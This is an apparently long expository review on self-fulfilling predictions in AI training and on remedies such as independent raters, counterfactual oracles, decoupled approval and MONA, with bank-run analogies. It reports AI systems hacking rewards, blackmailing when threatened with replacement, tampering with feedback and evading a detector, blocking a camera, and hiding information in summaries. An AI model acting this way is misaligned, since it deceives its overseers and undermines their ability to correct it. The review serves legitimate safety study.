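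After training on the first set, the largest model hacked its rewards in 9.1% of responses to test tasks, up from 4.7%. After training on the second, the rate fell to 3.5%. The rate for a separate model, Haiku, rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first set and fell to 2.9% after the second. Two of the smaller models each showed no effect from one of the sets. A more blatant form of cheating, in which the model tries to overwrite the code that grades its answer, remained very rare, occurring in 0.09% of attempts after the first set, compared with 0.02% for a model trained on neither set.

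Besides describing Claude, however, the first set of documents claimed that Anthropic's training environments were easy to exploit and that reward hacking was always the most efficient way to get reward. A model could have learned that cheating gets reward without forming any expectation about how models like itself behave. The experiment shows that claims in training text can change behavior, but it doesn't separate the effect of self-fulfilling expectations from that of ordinary beliefs about what works.

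#### The sceptics' reply

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, responds in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* to critics who fear that stories about dangerous AI will help cause it. The group accepts that this effect can happen but expects it to be small in ordinary training.

The main argument is that post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model how to behave, matters much more than the text the model first trained on. Claude doesn't act like the Terminator, and its interest in animal welfare is closer to its developer's views than to those of the average internet author. When it misbehaves, for example by flattering users, the cause is more often something post-training rewarded than something in that earlier text. The group expected post-training to use a growing share of computing power and thought its share of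 the influence on a model's values would probably grow too, though they knew of no formal argument for this.

The essay makes two objections to treating Hu and colleagues' result as a guide to real training. The first is that the researchers added their documents all together at the end, which makes them far more salient than the same text scattered through a huge corpus. The second is that realistic post-training removed most of the effect. Hu and colleagues report that it reduced attempts to overwrite the grading code to about zero and that the surviving effects were much weaker. In a less reassuring additional experiment, they trained models on the documents, gave them post-training that suppressed talk of seeking reward, and then rewarded cheating. Models whose documents described Claude as hacking its rewards returned to reward-seeking reasoning much more than the others did.

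The group also argues that one more story would make little difference, and that developers could filter out harmful text if it turned out to matter. If bad stories make models worse, good stories should make them better.

#### Experiments from 2026

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues addressed the objection about salience by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained three on the same 500 billion tokens of web text (a token is a word or part of a word) and, for two of these, added invented documents about AI, which made up about 1% of the training text. For the fourth, they replaced most text about AI with other text. They told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with one well-behaved option and one harmful but tempting one. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful option before any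 post-training.

| Text about AI in the training data | Scenarios that the invented documents covered | Scenarios that they didn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the most direct evidence against the sceptics, because it concerns text that people wrote, in its natural proportions. Removing that text made harmful choices less common. The third row supports the sceptics, since the extra bad examples had only a small effect, and none in new scenarios. The fourth row supports their guess that good stories would help.

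These models had learned only to predict text, so when one picks an option for "an AI assistant", it is in effect predicting what an assistant would pick. Expectation and conduct are almost the same thing at this stage, so it would be surprising if documents about AI made no difference. A harder test is whether the difference survives post-training. After post-training, and with a prompt that told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the harmful option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI. But the model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI now did better than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. They did only one run of each kind, so chance differences between runs may account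 for some of these results.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same documents on a more capable model, about the size of o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on as many about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training, with no safety training that might hide a difference. On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps between them. That order did not hold on more realistic tests. In conversations, the models trained on either set of documents behaved as well as the third copy or better. In agentic tasks, the three models' average scores were not significantly different.

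OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make AI alignment more prominent to the model. If so, the documents' claims about AI matter less than their topic, which is hard to reconcile with a self-fulfilling expectation.

Later results from Anthropic suggest the opposite. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why Claude sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios where it was threatened with replacement. It concludes that where safety training had left gaps, the model fell back on what it had learned from earlier text about how an AI would act in such a story. In one scenario, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the character it wants Claude to have) and stories about admirable AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%,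 even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In an experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

The model learned reasons and values from these documents as well as what to expect of AI systems, so expectations may not account for all of the improvement. That may also explain why Anthropic found a benefit and OpenAI did not. OpenAI used short fictional scenarios and followed them with training in maths and coding, whereas Kutasov and colleagues followed their documents with training in harmless behaviour. Together, the experiments suggest that ordinary bad press for AI does limited harm to a model that later gets thorough post-training. The bad press probably matters most in situations that post-training didn't cover.

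### The full loop with real raters

The music market comes closest to a closed loop with real people. Visitors' downloads changed the counts, the counts changed what later visitors did, and this continued for months. But the counts only recorded past choices, and no model learned from them, predicted approval of anything new, or acted on its predictions.

Other studies include a model but no people. Wei and colleagues simulated the users, and *Epistemic Traps* simulated the approval. The recommender experiments had real raters, but measured how they responded to a prediction, not what happened after several rounds of retraining on their responses. The experiments on text about AI used documents chosen by the researchers, so they didn't test whether a model's conduct affects the next model by changing what people write about AI.

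No experiment has yet measured the slope of the response map for real people rating a real assistant. Doing so would require starting different groups of raters at different predictions, exposing each group to the resulting conduct, and retraining the model only on that group's ratings. Using the numbers from the file example, one group could start at 30% and another at 80%. If raters follow the pair rule, the predictions would be about 6% and 83% after five rounds. If they respond in proportion to custom, the first group's prediction would stay at 30%, while the second's would fall to about 46% after five rounds and about 35% after ten. A few hundred ratings per round would be enough to distinguish these two cases.

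A developer with an established product could get a rougher answer from data it may already have, by comparing how long-standing users and complete newcomers rate the same actions. If people come to approve of what they are used to, the long-standing users should rate the assistant's usual behaviour more favourably. But they could also do so because people who dislike that behaviour tend to stop using the assistant. Randomly assigning newcomers to versions that behave differently would remove most of that problem, as long as the developer also collected ratings from those who quit.

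## Weakening the effect of predictions on ratings

In the file example, the bad equilibrium depends on the influence weight k, the share of the rating that comes from the assistant's habits. Lowering k flattens the response map, and if the map is flat enough, only one prediction can come true.

### Adding independent ratings

The simplest way to lower k is to replace some ratings with ones from people who know neither the prediction nor the assistant's usual conduct. If these make up a share m of all ratings, k falls from 0.8 to 0.8(1 − m). As k falls, the fixed points at 0.826 and 0.570 move closer together, and they meet at about 0.68 when k is about 0.733. Neither exists when k is lower than that. Replacing 9% of the ratings is enough to remove both, because it lowers k to 0.8 × 0.91 = 0.728.

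More divisive actions need more independent ratings. If 40% of independent raters approved of deletion, the developer would have to replace about 17% of the ratings to leave only one fixed point. If independent raters were evenly split, the developer would have to replace 37.5%.

With 10% replaced, the response map is

T(a) = 0.084 + 0.72 · a²/(a² + (1−a)²),

and the only prediction that comes true is about 0.09. The bad equilibrium is gone, but the ratings still misrepresent what people think, since 30% would approve independently. Most raters still go by custom, and by custom the assistant hardly ever deletes anything. Even if half of the ratings were independent, approval would settle at about 0.205.

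The developer can avoid this error by keeping the independent ratings separate. Out of 1,000 ratings, 100 would be independent, and about 30 of those would be approvals. An estimate from so few could easily be off by nine points, but it would be right on average. The developer could also use these 100 ratings to detect the bad equilibrium, where about 83% of ordinary raters approve.

#### How long the change has to last

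An assistant that starts at 0.826 doesn't leave the bad equilibrium at once. With 10% of ratings replaced, the curve of T passes just below the diagonal near 0.68, and there each round of full retraining lowers the prediction by less than a point. A larger share of independent ratings works faster and needs fewer of them in total:

| Share of ratings replaced | Rounds until the prediction is below 0.570 | Independent ratings used, as a multiple of one round's ratings |
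|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 5 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 3 | 0.9 |
| 60% | 1 | 0.6 |

Once the prediction is below 0.570, the developer can stop. The influence weight returns to 0.8 and the bad equilibrium exists again, but retraining now leads to 0.064, so a temporary change can have a permanent effect. The developer should continue until the prediction is well below 0.570, since chance differences between batches, or a later influx of users from a product that deletes files by default, could push it back over the boundary. Permanently keeping 10% of ratings independent protects against this, because then there is no high fixed point to return to.

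The main difficulty is finding suitable raters, because it is easy to hide a prediction from them but hard to hide how a widely used product usually behaves. Newcomers are independent only until they get used to the assistant, and some will already have expectations from a rival product. Paid testers are easier to recruit, but their own files are not at risk.

### Recovering the independent part from retraining

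Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can sometimes reveal the independent part of the ratings without any independent raters. In the basic model, if a developer deploys predictions f, the average outcome for item x is

αf*(x) + βf(x).

Here f* is the stable signal (the part of the outcome that the model doesn't affect), α is the signal's strength, and β is the strength of the model's influence. Hardt's example is a video site that predicts how long people will watch each video. The stable signal might be a video's quality, and the prediction affects watch time because the site displays videos with high predicted watch times more prominently.

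In each round, the developer chooses new predictions that minimise the squared error plus a penalty, δ times the square of the prediction. If the average outcome for an item is m, the best prediction p minimises (p − m)² + δp². The slope of this expression is zero when p = m/(1 + δ). Substituting the average outcome for m gives the update rule:

fₜ₊₁ = (αf* + βfₜ)/(1 + δ).

Setting fₜ₊₁ equal to fₜ gives the fixed point αf*/(1 + δ − β). Each round multiplies the distance from this point by β/(1 + δ), so retraining converges if β is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. Without a penalty (δ = 0), that range is only −1 to 1. A large enough penalty makes retraining converge however strong the influence is, and Hardt notes that δ = 2β is always enough when β is positive.

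Suppose quality alone would bring video A 10 minutes of viewing and video B 5, and that β = 1.5. The site starts with the wrong ranking, predicting 4 minutes for A and 8 for B. Without a penalty, both predictions grow forever. With a penalty of δ = 2, the predictions for A and B are 5.33 and 5.67 after one round and 6 and 4.5 after two, and they settle at 6.67 and 3.33. The final ranking is right, but people watch A for 20 minutes and B for 10, three times as long as predicted.

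#### Measuring the influence in two steps

Two rounds of retraining are enough to measure β. Each change in an item's prediction is β/(1 + δ) times the one before, so

β = (1 + δ)(f₂ − f₁)/(f₁ − f₀), and αf* = (1 + δ)f₁ − βf₀.

The predictions for video A were 4, 5.33 and 6. The second change in the prediction is half the first, so β = 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The signal is therefore 3 × 5.33 − 1.5 × 4 = 10, which is the correct value.

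The same method works in the file example if raters recall a single occasion, so that T(a) = 0.06 + 0.8a. Retraining without a penalty from a prediction of 0.60 gives 0.54 and then 0.492. These three predictions give β = 0.8 and a signal of 0.06. The independent views have the remaining weight of 0.2, so the independent rate is 0.06/0.2 = 0.30.

A penalty would do harm here. With δ = 1, the prediction for deletion would settle at 0.05 instead of 0.30. An action that 60% of independent raters approve of would settle at 0.10, so the assistant would rank the two actions correctly but hardly ever take either. Hardt states that retraining recovers the direction of the signal but not its size. The direction may be enough for ranking options, but deciding whether to act at all also requires the size.

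#### What the result assumes

The most important assumption is that outcomes respond linearly to predictions, which isn't true under the original pair rule. Two rounds of retraining from 0.80 give predictions of about 0.813 and 0.820. The formulas then give an independent rate of 0.83, so a developer who relied on them would mistake the bad equilibrium for people's own opinion. A developer who started exactly at 0.826 would learn nothing, because retraining wouldn't change the prediction. Hardt extends the result to yes-or-no outcomes whose log-odds respond linearly, but the file example doesn't meet that condition either.

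In the file example, a small penalty (δ = 0.06) removes the bad equilibrium and leaves only the fixed point at about 0.06. But this works only because the penalty moves every prediction towards zero, which is the right direction in this case. Under the pair rule, an action that 70% of independent raters approve of can get stuck at 17% approval, and the same penalty would lower that to 16%.

Both β and the signal must also stay the same from one round to the next. Otherwise, the ratio of two changes no longer gives β. Hardt's basic results also assume that every kind of item keeps appearing in the data and there are enough data to measure averages exactly. With 1,000 ratings per round, chance alone would typically shift the estimate of 0.8 in the file example by almost 0.4.

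Predictions can influence some items more than others. Retraining still converges if the penalty is large enough for the most strongly affected item, but the ranking may be wrong. Suppose δ = 2, and predictions have no effect on how long people watch video A but affect video B with β = 2. The predictions settle at 10/3 for A and 5/1 for B, so the worse video ranks higher. An approval model could likewise favour actions on which people's opinions are easiest to change.

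For systems that only need a ranking, Hardt suggests rescaling all the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round instead of using the penalty. If the influence is positive and equally strong for all items, the ranking then approaches the stable signal's ranking, but slowly when the influence is strong. For example, if 90% of the outcome comes from the model and 10% from quality, the remaining error shrinks by about 10% per round.

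### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Another approach is to train a predictor only on outcomes that its predictions couldn't have affected. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose this for an oracle, an AI system that does nothing but answer questions. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. The oracle gives its answer, and a random draw decides whether anyone will see it.
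2. Usually people read the answer. The oracle gets a reward of zero, and its operators shut it down before anyone reads what it wrote.
3. Occasionally the system hides the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automated scorer waits for the true outcome and grades the answer with a proper scoring rule.

The oracle can earn a reward only when its answer is erased and nobody reads it. Its best answer is therefore the average of F given E, where F is the quantity in question and E is the erasure. That average doesn't depend on the answer, so there is only one correct answer and the oracle gains nothing by influencing people.

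Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero on the hidden predictions but not on the published ones. A published prediction for that company would have come true only if it had been 10.5.

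#### Use with raters

This would be easy to do for an approval model whose predictions appear on screen. A labelling tool could hide its suggestion from a random 5% of raters and train only on their answers. The suggestion can't affect those answers, however strongly it influences the other raters. If raters responded to a displayed number as the pair rule describes, the model would learn to predict only 0.30. It would then look inaccurate, because only about 18% of the raters who saw that number would approve.

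The method is much less effective against custom. Raters in the original file example never see the prediction, so hiding it changes nothing. The developer would need raters who had never got used to the assistant, which brings back the problem of recruiting independent raters.

Restricting the oracle to a short list of answers doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose this second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, to prevent an answer from containing a manipulative message. But people still read its answers, and the researchers warn against questions where giving an unlikely answer can make it likely. "Will most people approve of deletion?" is such a question if the assistant acts on the reply, since approval is 86% when the assistant always deletes and 6% when it never does.

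#### Objections

The online discussion *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* raises the objection that an oracle's answers can become arbitrarily wrong once people read them, because the oracle predicts a world in which nobody does. One reply in the thread is that any effects of reading the answers would at least be accidental, since the oracle doesn't search for self-fulfilling answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that the error is sometimes desirable, because people who ask about future risks want to make the prediction false by acting on it.

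Learning can also be slow. If the system hides 1% of answers, 99% of its experience provides no feedback. One participant in the discussion worried that the many zero rewards could also mislead a learning system, and another suggested skipping the training update when people read the answer. That seems to stop the zeros from misleading the system, but learning would still be slow. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the oracle's model of the world, so people can read every real answer. The oracle must then predict what would happen if nobody read its answers, which is difficult to learn if people always read them.

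Several oracles can undermine one another. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that if the system hides one oracle's answer, nobody should ask a second oracle the same question. Otherwise people would read the second answer, and the first oracle would be predicting a world that the second had influenced. Two companies could unknowingly cause this problem if each hid its own approval predictions from a few raters who could still see the other's.

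The most serious objections concern very capable systems. The design needs an automated scorer that the oracle can't manipulate, and one critic argued that this only moves the problem to the scorer. It also needs an oracle that maximises only its reward for the current question. In another discussion, *Oracle paper*, one participant asked whether an oracle could give the same manipulative answer to every question until somebody read it. The reply was that the design rewards each episode separately, so an oracle that maximises its reward doesn't optimise for the long term. This assumes that training produces such an oracle, which the scoring rule doesn't guarantee. A separate comment raised a problem that could arise even with separate episodes. An oracle might reason that if it gives a certain answer, similar oracles in the past probably gave the same one. Like an evidential agent, it would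 then treat its choice as linked to answers that people may already have read.

### Rating an action other than the one taken

An agent that acts in the world can't hide its actions the way an oracle can hide its answers. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) instead separates the action the agent takes from the feedback it receives. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other. Training changes only the probability of the action it asked about.

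Suppose an assistant can do its job, which people rate at 0.6, or tamper with the counter that records its ratings, which they rate at 0.2. Tampering adds 1 to the next score recorded. In ordinary training, the assistant gets feedback on the action it took, so tampering scores 1.2 and doing its job scores 0.6. With decoupled approval, the assistant asks for feedback on an action chosen independently of the one it took, so the extra point can go to either action. If it tampers half the time, the average recorded scores are 1.1 for doing its job and 0.7 for tampering. Both are 0.5 too high, but doing its job still scores 0.4 more.

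The proof generalises this. Let d(q) be the supervisor's true approval of the queried action q, let c be the distortion that the agent's real action causes, and let π(q) be the probability that the policy chooses q. The expected training update is proportional to the average of (d(q) + c) · ∇ln π(q), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. Since c and q are independent, this equals

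average of d(q) · ∇ln π(q) + (average of c) × (average of ∇ln π(q)).

The last average is always zero because probabilities add up to 1, so raising some must lower others. The distortion therefore drops out, and training moves in the same direction as with honest feedback.

#### Experiments

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world where the distance between two blocks represents the feedback score, so an agent can change its score by pushing a block. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each, then opens a door to reach a large one worth 10. The table shows how often the blocks gave a badly wrong score at some point in an episode, and how many points the agent actually earned.

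| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure feedback, which the agent can't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

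The agent with secure feedback had no reason to tamper, so its 6% is probably the rate at which agents bump into the blocks by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate. But most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from using approval and having the agent consider only its next rating. Without decoupling, those agents didn't seek out the blocks but tampered when they came across them.

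Uesato and colleagues also tried using a detector to penalise tampering. On an agent that hadn't trained against it, the detector caught every episode with tampering. A new agent trained with the penalty learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

The approval in these experiments came from a neural network trained on the true rewards, not from people. Training took roughly 100 million steps, far more than human supervisors could rate. Real supervisors would also find it harder to judge an action that the agent didn't take, because they would have to imagine its results.

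#### Why it doesn't help against custom

The proof requires the distortion to be the same whichever action the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues say this assumption is too strong for many real settings. One exception they describe is "self-aggrandizing" actions, which raise the feedback specifically for questions about themselves. Deletion is one of these in the file example, because a habit of deleting files makes people more favourable to deletion and less favourable to restraint. If the assistant leaves the files alone today and asks a rater about deletion, the rater still remembers last week's deletions, so the answer follows the same response map, with the same three fixed points.

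Decoupling would remove an influence that raised all ratings equally. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant gradually disposes its user to give high ratings. If the user becomes equally generous towards every action, the generosity cancels out.

### Approval before the outcome is known

An agent that plans ahead could also create a custom on purpose. Suppose the file assistant earns a point for each approved deletion and nothing for restraint. If it starts deleting at every opportunity, only a few raters will approve at first, but 86% will once raters are used to it. An agent that maximises its total points over many months therefore has a reason to accept the early disapproval.

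*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, that removes this reason. Training rewards each action only for its immediate score, so an early action gets no credit for later ratings that it makes possible. To keep the agent useful on long tasks, an overseer adds a score for how much the action seems likely to help in future, without seeing what it leads to. Decoupled approval, by contrast, changes which action the supervisor rates.

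Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings:

- **Programming:** A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. With MONA, its measured scores were lower but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.
- **Loan applications:** A model summarised each application without mentioning nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers had made nationality a perfect predictor of the right answer. The model with ordinary training learned to hide the information in its tone, for example by describing identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA did not.
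- **A grid world:** An agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. With ordinary training it blocked the camera and pushed in a second box for extra reward, and with MONA it pushed in only one.

The overseer's ignorance of the outcome was essential. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The hidden signals returned because they helped the copy make decisions that scored well.

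#### Limits and later tests

MONA doesn't prevent an agent from gaining approval through a single bad action, such as flattering a user. The agent still has an incentive to make the current overseer think well of its current action. Farquhar and colleagues also expect some loss of performance, since an overseer won't approve of a brilliant plan that nobody understands. They present the method as preparation for much more capable systems and don't recommend it for today's.

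In the file example, MONA would stop an assistant from building a custom for later gain, but it wouldn't undo a custom that already existed. An overseer who is used to deletions would approve of the next one in advance. Rating actions before their results are known may even help the custom survive, because the overseer doesn't see when a user turns out to need a deleted file.

The experiments also used overseers' scores that the researchers designed, but a large system would probably need a learned approval model to produce them. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested a learned model in the grid world. In data released with the original work, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary training. With MONA, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath's best agent with a learned overseer also never cheated, but it did the task as intended only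 11.9% of the time.

This result is hard to interpret, as Heath acknowledges. The new agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so longer training could lead either to success or to cheating. Heath also trained the overseer on labelled examples of intended and cheating behaviour, so the experiment didn't test an overseer that learns from ratings from people already used to the agent.

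## Rules that stop a bad prediction from confirming itself

Recruiting raters who don't know an assistant's habits is slow and expensive. A promise about what will happen if a bad prediction starts to come true can sometimes stop the prediction from confirming itself at lower cost. People who know about the promise may have no reason to act on the prediction, and then nobody has to carry out the promise. The standard example is the bank run, which Merton also used to introduce self-fulfilling prophecies.

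### How deposit insurance prevents a run

Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, showed how a bank with perfectly safe investments can fail because its depositors expect it to. Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, gives a numerical example. A hundred people each deposit $1, and the bank invests the money in a project. Each dollar returns $2 after two periods, but only $1 if the bank pulls it out after one. A quarter of the depositors will need their money early. Nobody knows in advance which ones, and the bank can't check whether someone who withdraws early needs the money. It promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and divides whatever is left among those who wait.

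If only the 25 people in need withdraw, the bank pulls $32 out of the project, or $1.28 for each of them. The remaining $68 grows to $136, or $1.813 for each of the other 75, so they do better by waiting. But if everyone tries to withdraw, the bank runs out of money after 78 people, and anyone who waits gets nothing. Each depositor who expects this will withdraw too. A forecast that 25% will withdraw therefore comes true, and so does a forecast that everyone will. Waiting pays more than withdrawing only if fewer than 56.25% of depositors withdraw early. If half do, those who wait get $1.44 each, but if 60% do, they get $1.16, less than the $1.28 from withdrawing.

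A bank that promised only $1 for early withdrawals would never face a run, but its customers would do no better than if they owned the project themselves. Promising more than $1 makes the bank useful to them but also exposes it to runs.

Deposit insurance prevents a bank run while still letting people withdraw early. If the government guarantees $1.813 to everyone who waits, people who don't need their money early do best by waiting, whatever they expect others to do. Only 25 people withdraw early, and the government pays nothing. Diamond and Dybvig write that if the promise of insurance is credible, "the promise will not need to be fulfilled". The guarantee strengthens the incentive to wait, whereas a hiring quota can fail because it weakens workers' incentive to train.

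The same idea works outside banking. Dybvig's Nobel lecture, *Multiple Equilibria* (2022), describes a technology such as the telephone, which is worth buying only if enough other people buy it. A guarantee of a minimum number of users removes the equilibrium in which nobody buys, and it costs nothing once enough people join. A discount for early buyers could also get people to join, but somebody would have to pay for it.

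### What makes the promise credible, and what it costs

If all 100 depositors asked for $1.28, the bank would owe $128 and have only $100. A private insurer would need reserves to make its promise believable, but a government can raise the money through taxes, even from people who have already withdrawn. Diamond adds that an insurance law commits the government in advance, whereas a central bank usually decides case by case whether to lend to a troubled bank.

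A bank could also threaten to stop paying after 25 withdrawals. Everyone who waited would then be sure of $1.813, so the threat would prevent a run if depositors believed it. Ennis and Keister (2007), in *Bank Runs and Institutions*, argue that the authorities typically wouldn't want to carry it out. In a run, people reach the counter in random order, so after 25 withdrawals about 19 of the 75 people left would need their money right away. A benevolent authority would let more people withdraw. Depositors who foresee this have a reason to run, because less will be left for those who wait.

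Partial deposit insurance can be poor value. Dybvig stresses that only full insurance removes the incentive to run. When the American bank Continental Illinois failed, many uninsured depositors ran and regulators then covered most of them anyway, so the regulators paid for full insurance but got only part of its benefit.

The main drawback of insurance is moral hazard: people take more risk when somebody else bears the loss. Insured depositors have little reason to care how their bank invests, so its managers can gamble at the insurer's expense. The basic model leaves this out because its investments are safe. Diamond and Dybvig expected that insurance for real banks would have to come with regulation.

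### A trigger for independent ratings

The developer of the file assistant could make a similar promise. Whenever predicted approval is above a trigger, only independent ratings will count in that round of retraining. The response map stays the same up to the trigger, and above it the result is always 0.30. The effect depends on where the developer sets the trigger:

| Trigger | Predictions that come true | Where full retraining leads |
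|---|---|---|
| Between 0.064 and 0.30 | 0.064 and 0.30 | To 0.30 from above the trigger, otherwise to 0.064 |
| Between 0.30 and 0.570 | 0.064 | To 0.064 from any start |
| Between 0.570 and 0.826 | 0.064 and 0.570 | To 0.064 from any start except 0.570 |
| Above 0.826 | 0.064, 0.570 and 0.826 | The bad equilibrium remains |

Suppose the trigger is 0.50 and the assistant is at the bad equilibrium. The first round uses independent ratings, so the prediction drops from 0.826 to 0.30. Ordinary ratings then count again, and the prediction falls to 0.184, 0.099 and eventually 0.064. The developer needs independent raters for only one round. 100 raters would be enough, because an estimate from 100 ratings would almost never reach 0.50 when the true rate is 0.30.

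With a trigger below 0.30, the prediction of 0.30 also comes true, because it is above the trigger and is therefore based on independent ratings. This outcome is the most accurate measure of independent opinion, but the developer has to keep paying for the ratings.

A trigger between 0.570 and 0.826 works with full retraining but not with small steps. If the trigger is 0.70 and each round closes a tenth of the gap, independent ratings lower the prediction from 0.71 to about 0.67. Custom then raises it until it passes 0.70 again. This cycle repeats, so the prediction hovers just below the trigger and the developer keeps calling in independent raters. A trigger below 0.570 avoids this because once the prediction falls below the trigger, custom lowers it further.

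The audit also has to replace enough of the ratings. If it replaced only 5% of them instead of all of them, there would still be a fixed point at about 0.77. With a trigger of 0.50, the developer would then pay for independent ratings in every round and still have a bad equilibrium, much as the regulators of Continental Illinois paid without preventing the run.

#### Who has to believe the promise

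Depositors stay calm because they foresee what the government would do. Announcing the rule wouldn't change the ratings in the file example, because those raters judge by custom and don't look ahead. So the developer has to carry out the audit at least once to leave the bad equilibrium.

An announcement could affect an agent that plans ahead. Suppose the assistant gains a point for each approved deletion and loses one for each rejected one. If it always deletes, it eventually averages 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72 points per deletion under ordinary ratings, but 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 under independent ratings. An agent that expected the audit to last would have no reason to make deletion customary, and the audit would never happen.

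But the rule has a loophole. The audit lowers the prediction to 0.30, so ordinary ratings count again in the next round. An assistant that ignored the prediction and kept deleting would alternate between gaining 0.72 points and losing 0.40, so it would still gain on average. The developer could close the loophole by continuing the audit until both the assistant's prediction and its conduct had changed.

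The developer must also be willing to carry out the audit it promised. The audit comes due just when the product appears popular, and would lower measured approval from 83% to 30%. The developer might be tempted to waive it, as authorities are tempted to relax a freeze on deposits. The promise would be easier to believe if the audit were automatic or controlled by an outside body. The audit also creates a moral hazard, because a team that relies on it may take less care over the assistant's first predictions, and the audit can't bring back deleted files.

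#### Actions that most people approve of

A single upper trigger does not work for some actions. Suppose 70% of independent raters approve of an action, but its predicted approval is stuck at 17% because the assistant hardly ever does it. An upper trigger set at 50% would never call in independent raters. The developer would need a lower trigger, which calls them in when the prediction is too low.

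Using both triggers for every action would cause a different problem. If a lower trigger of 0.20 applied to file deletion, independent ratings would raise the prediction from 0.064 to 0.30. Custom would then bring it down to 0.184, and the next audit would raise it to 0.30 again, so no prediction would ever come true. The developer could instead audit each action once at the start and choose the trigger that fits the result.

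### The Taylor principle

Central banks use a more gradual rule against self-fulfilling expectations of inflation. The rule, called the Taylor principle, is that the interest rate should rise by more than inflation does. Suppose people expect inflation to be one percentage point higher than before. If the central bank raises its interest rate by only half a point, the real cost of borrowing, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation, falls by half a point. People borrow and spend more, which raises prices and helps the expectation come true. If the bank instead raises the rate by one and a half points, the real cost of borrowing rises, people spend less, and the extra inflation doesn't last.

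Evans and Honkapohja's *Learning in Macroeconomics* reports an exact condition, which James Bullard and Kaushik Mitra proved in 2002 for a standard model. The bank sets its rate by adding χ_π times current inflation to χ_x times the output gap, which measures how far production is above its normal level. There is one equilibrium, and people can learn it, exactly when

λ(χ_π − 1) + (1 − β)χ_x > 0.

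Here λ is the effect of the output gap on inflation, and β, which is slightly below 1, is the effect of expected future inflation on current inflation. If the bank ignores output, χ_π must be above 1. If λ = 0.1, β = 0.99 and χ_x = 0.5, χ_π only needs to be above 0.95, because the bank's response to output lowers the threshold.

The file assistant could follow a similar rule. For every point by which predicted approval exceeds 30%, it deletes r points less often than it would if it followed the prediction, and for every point below 30%, it deletes r points more often. This reduces the steepest slope of the response map from 1.6 to 1.6(1 − r), so any r between 0.375 and 1 leaves only one fixed point. With r = 0.5, that fixed point is about 0.11. To use this rule, the developer needs a rough idea of the independent rate, but doesn't need independent raters in every round.

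#### When the response is too strong

If the response is very strong, full retraining can keep alternating between two predictions, even though the response map has only one fixed point. With r = 3, a prediction of 0.80 makes the assistant stop deleting altogether, and approval falls to 6%. The next prediction, 0.06, makes it delete 78% of the time, and approval returns to about 80%.

According to *Learning in Macroeconomics*, a rule that has the central bank respond to forecasts instead of current data works if χ_π (the response to inflation) is above 1 and χ_x (the response to the output gap) is small. If both are large enough, the economy can come to depend on a sunspot, a random signal unrelated to economic fundamentals, and people can learn to expect this. In the same model, sunspot equilibria never seem to be learnable when the bank responds to current data.

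A simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose the bank reacts so strongly to forecasts that today's inflation, measured from its normal level, is −2 times the inflation people expect tomorrow. Normal inflation every day is an equilibrium. But suppose people believe that an irrelevant signal puts inflation one point above normal today and half a point below normal tomorrow. Today's inflation is then −2 × −0.5 = 1, just as they believed. The negative response doesn't prevent people from learning this pattern, because a fixed point can be E-stable however steep the negative slope is.

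### Slightly different information

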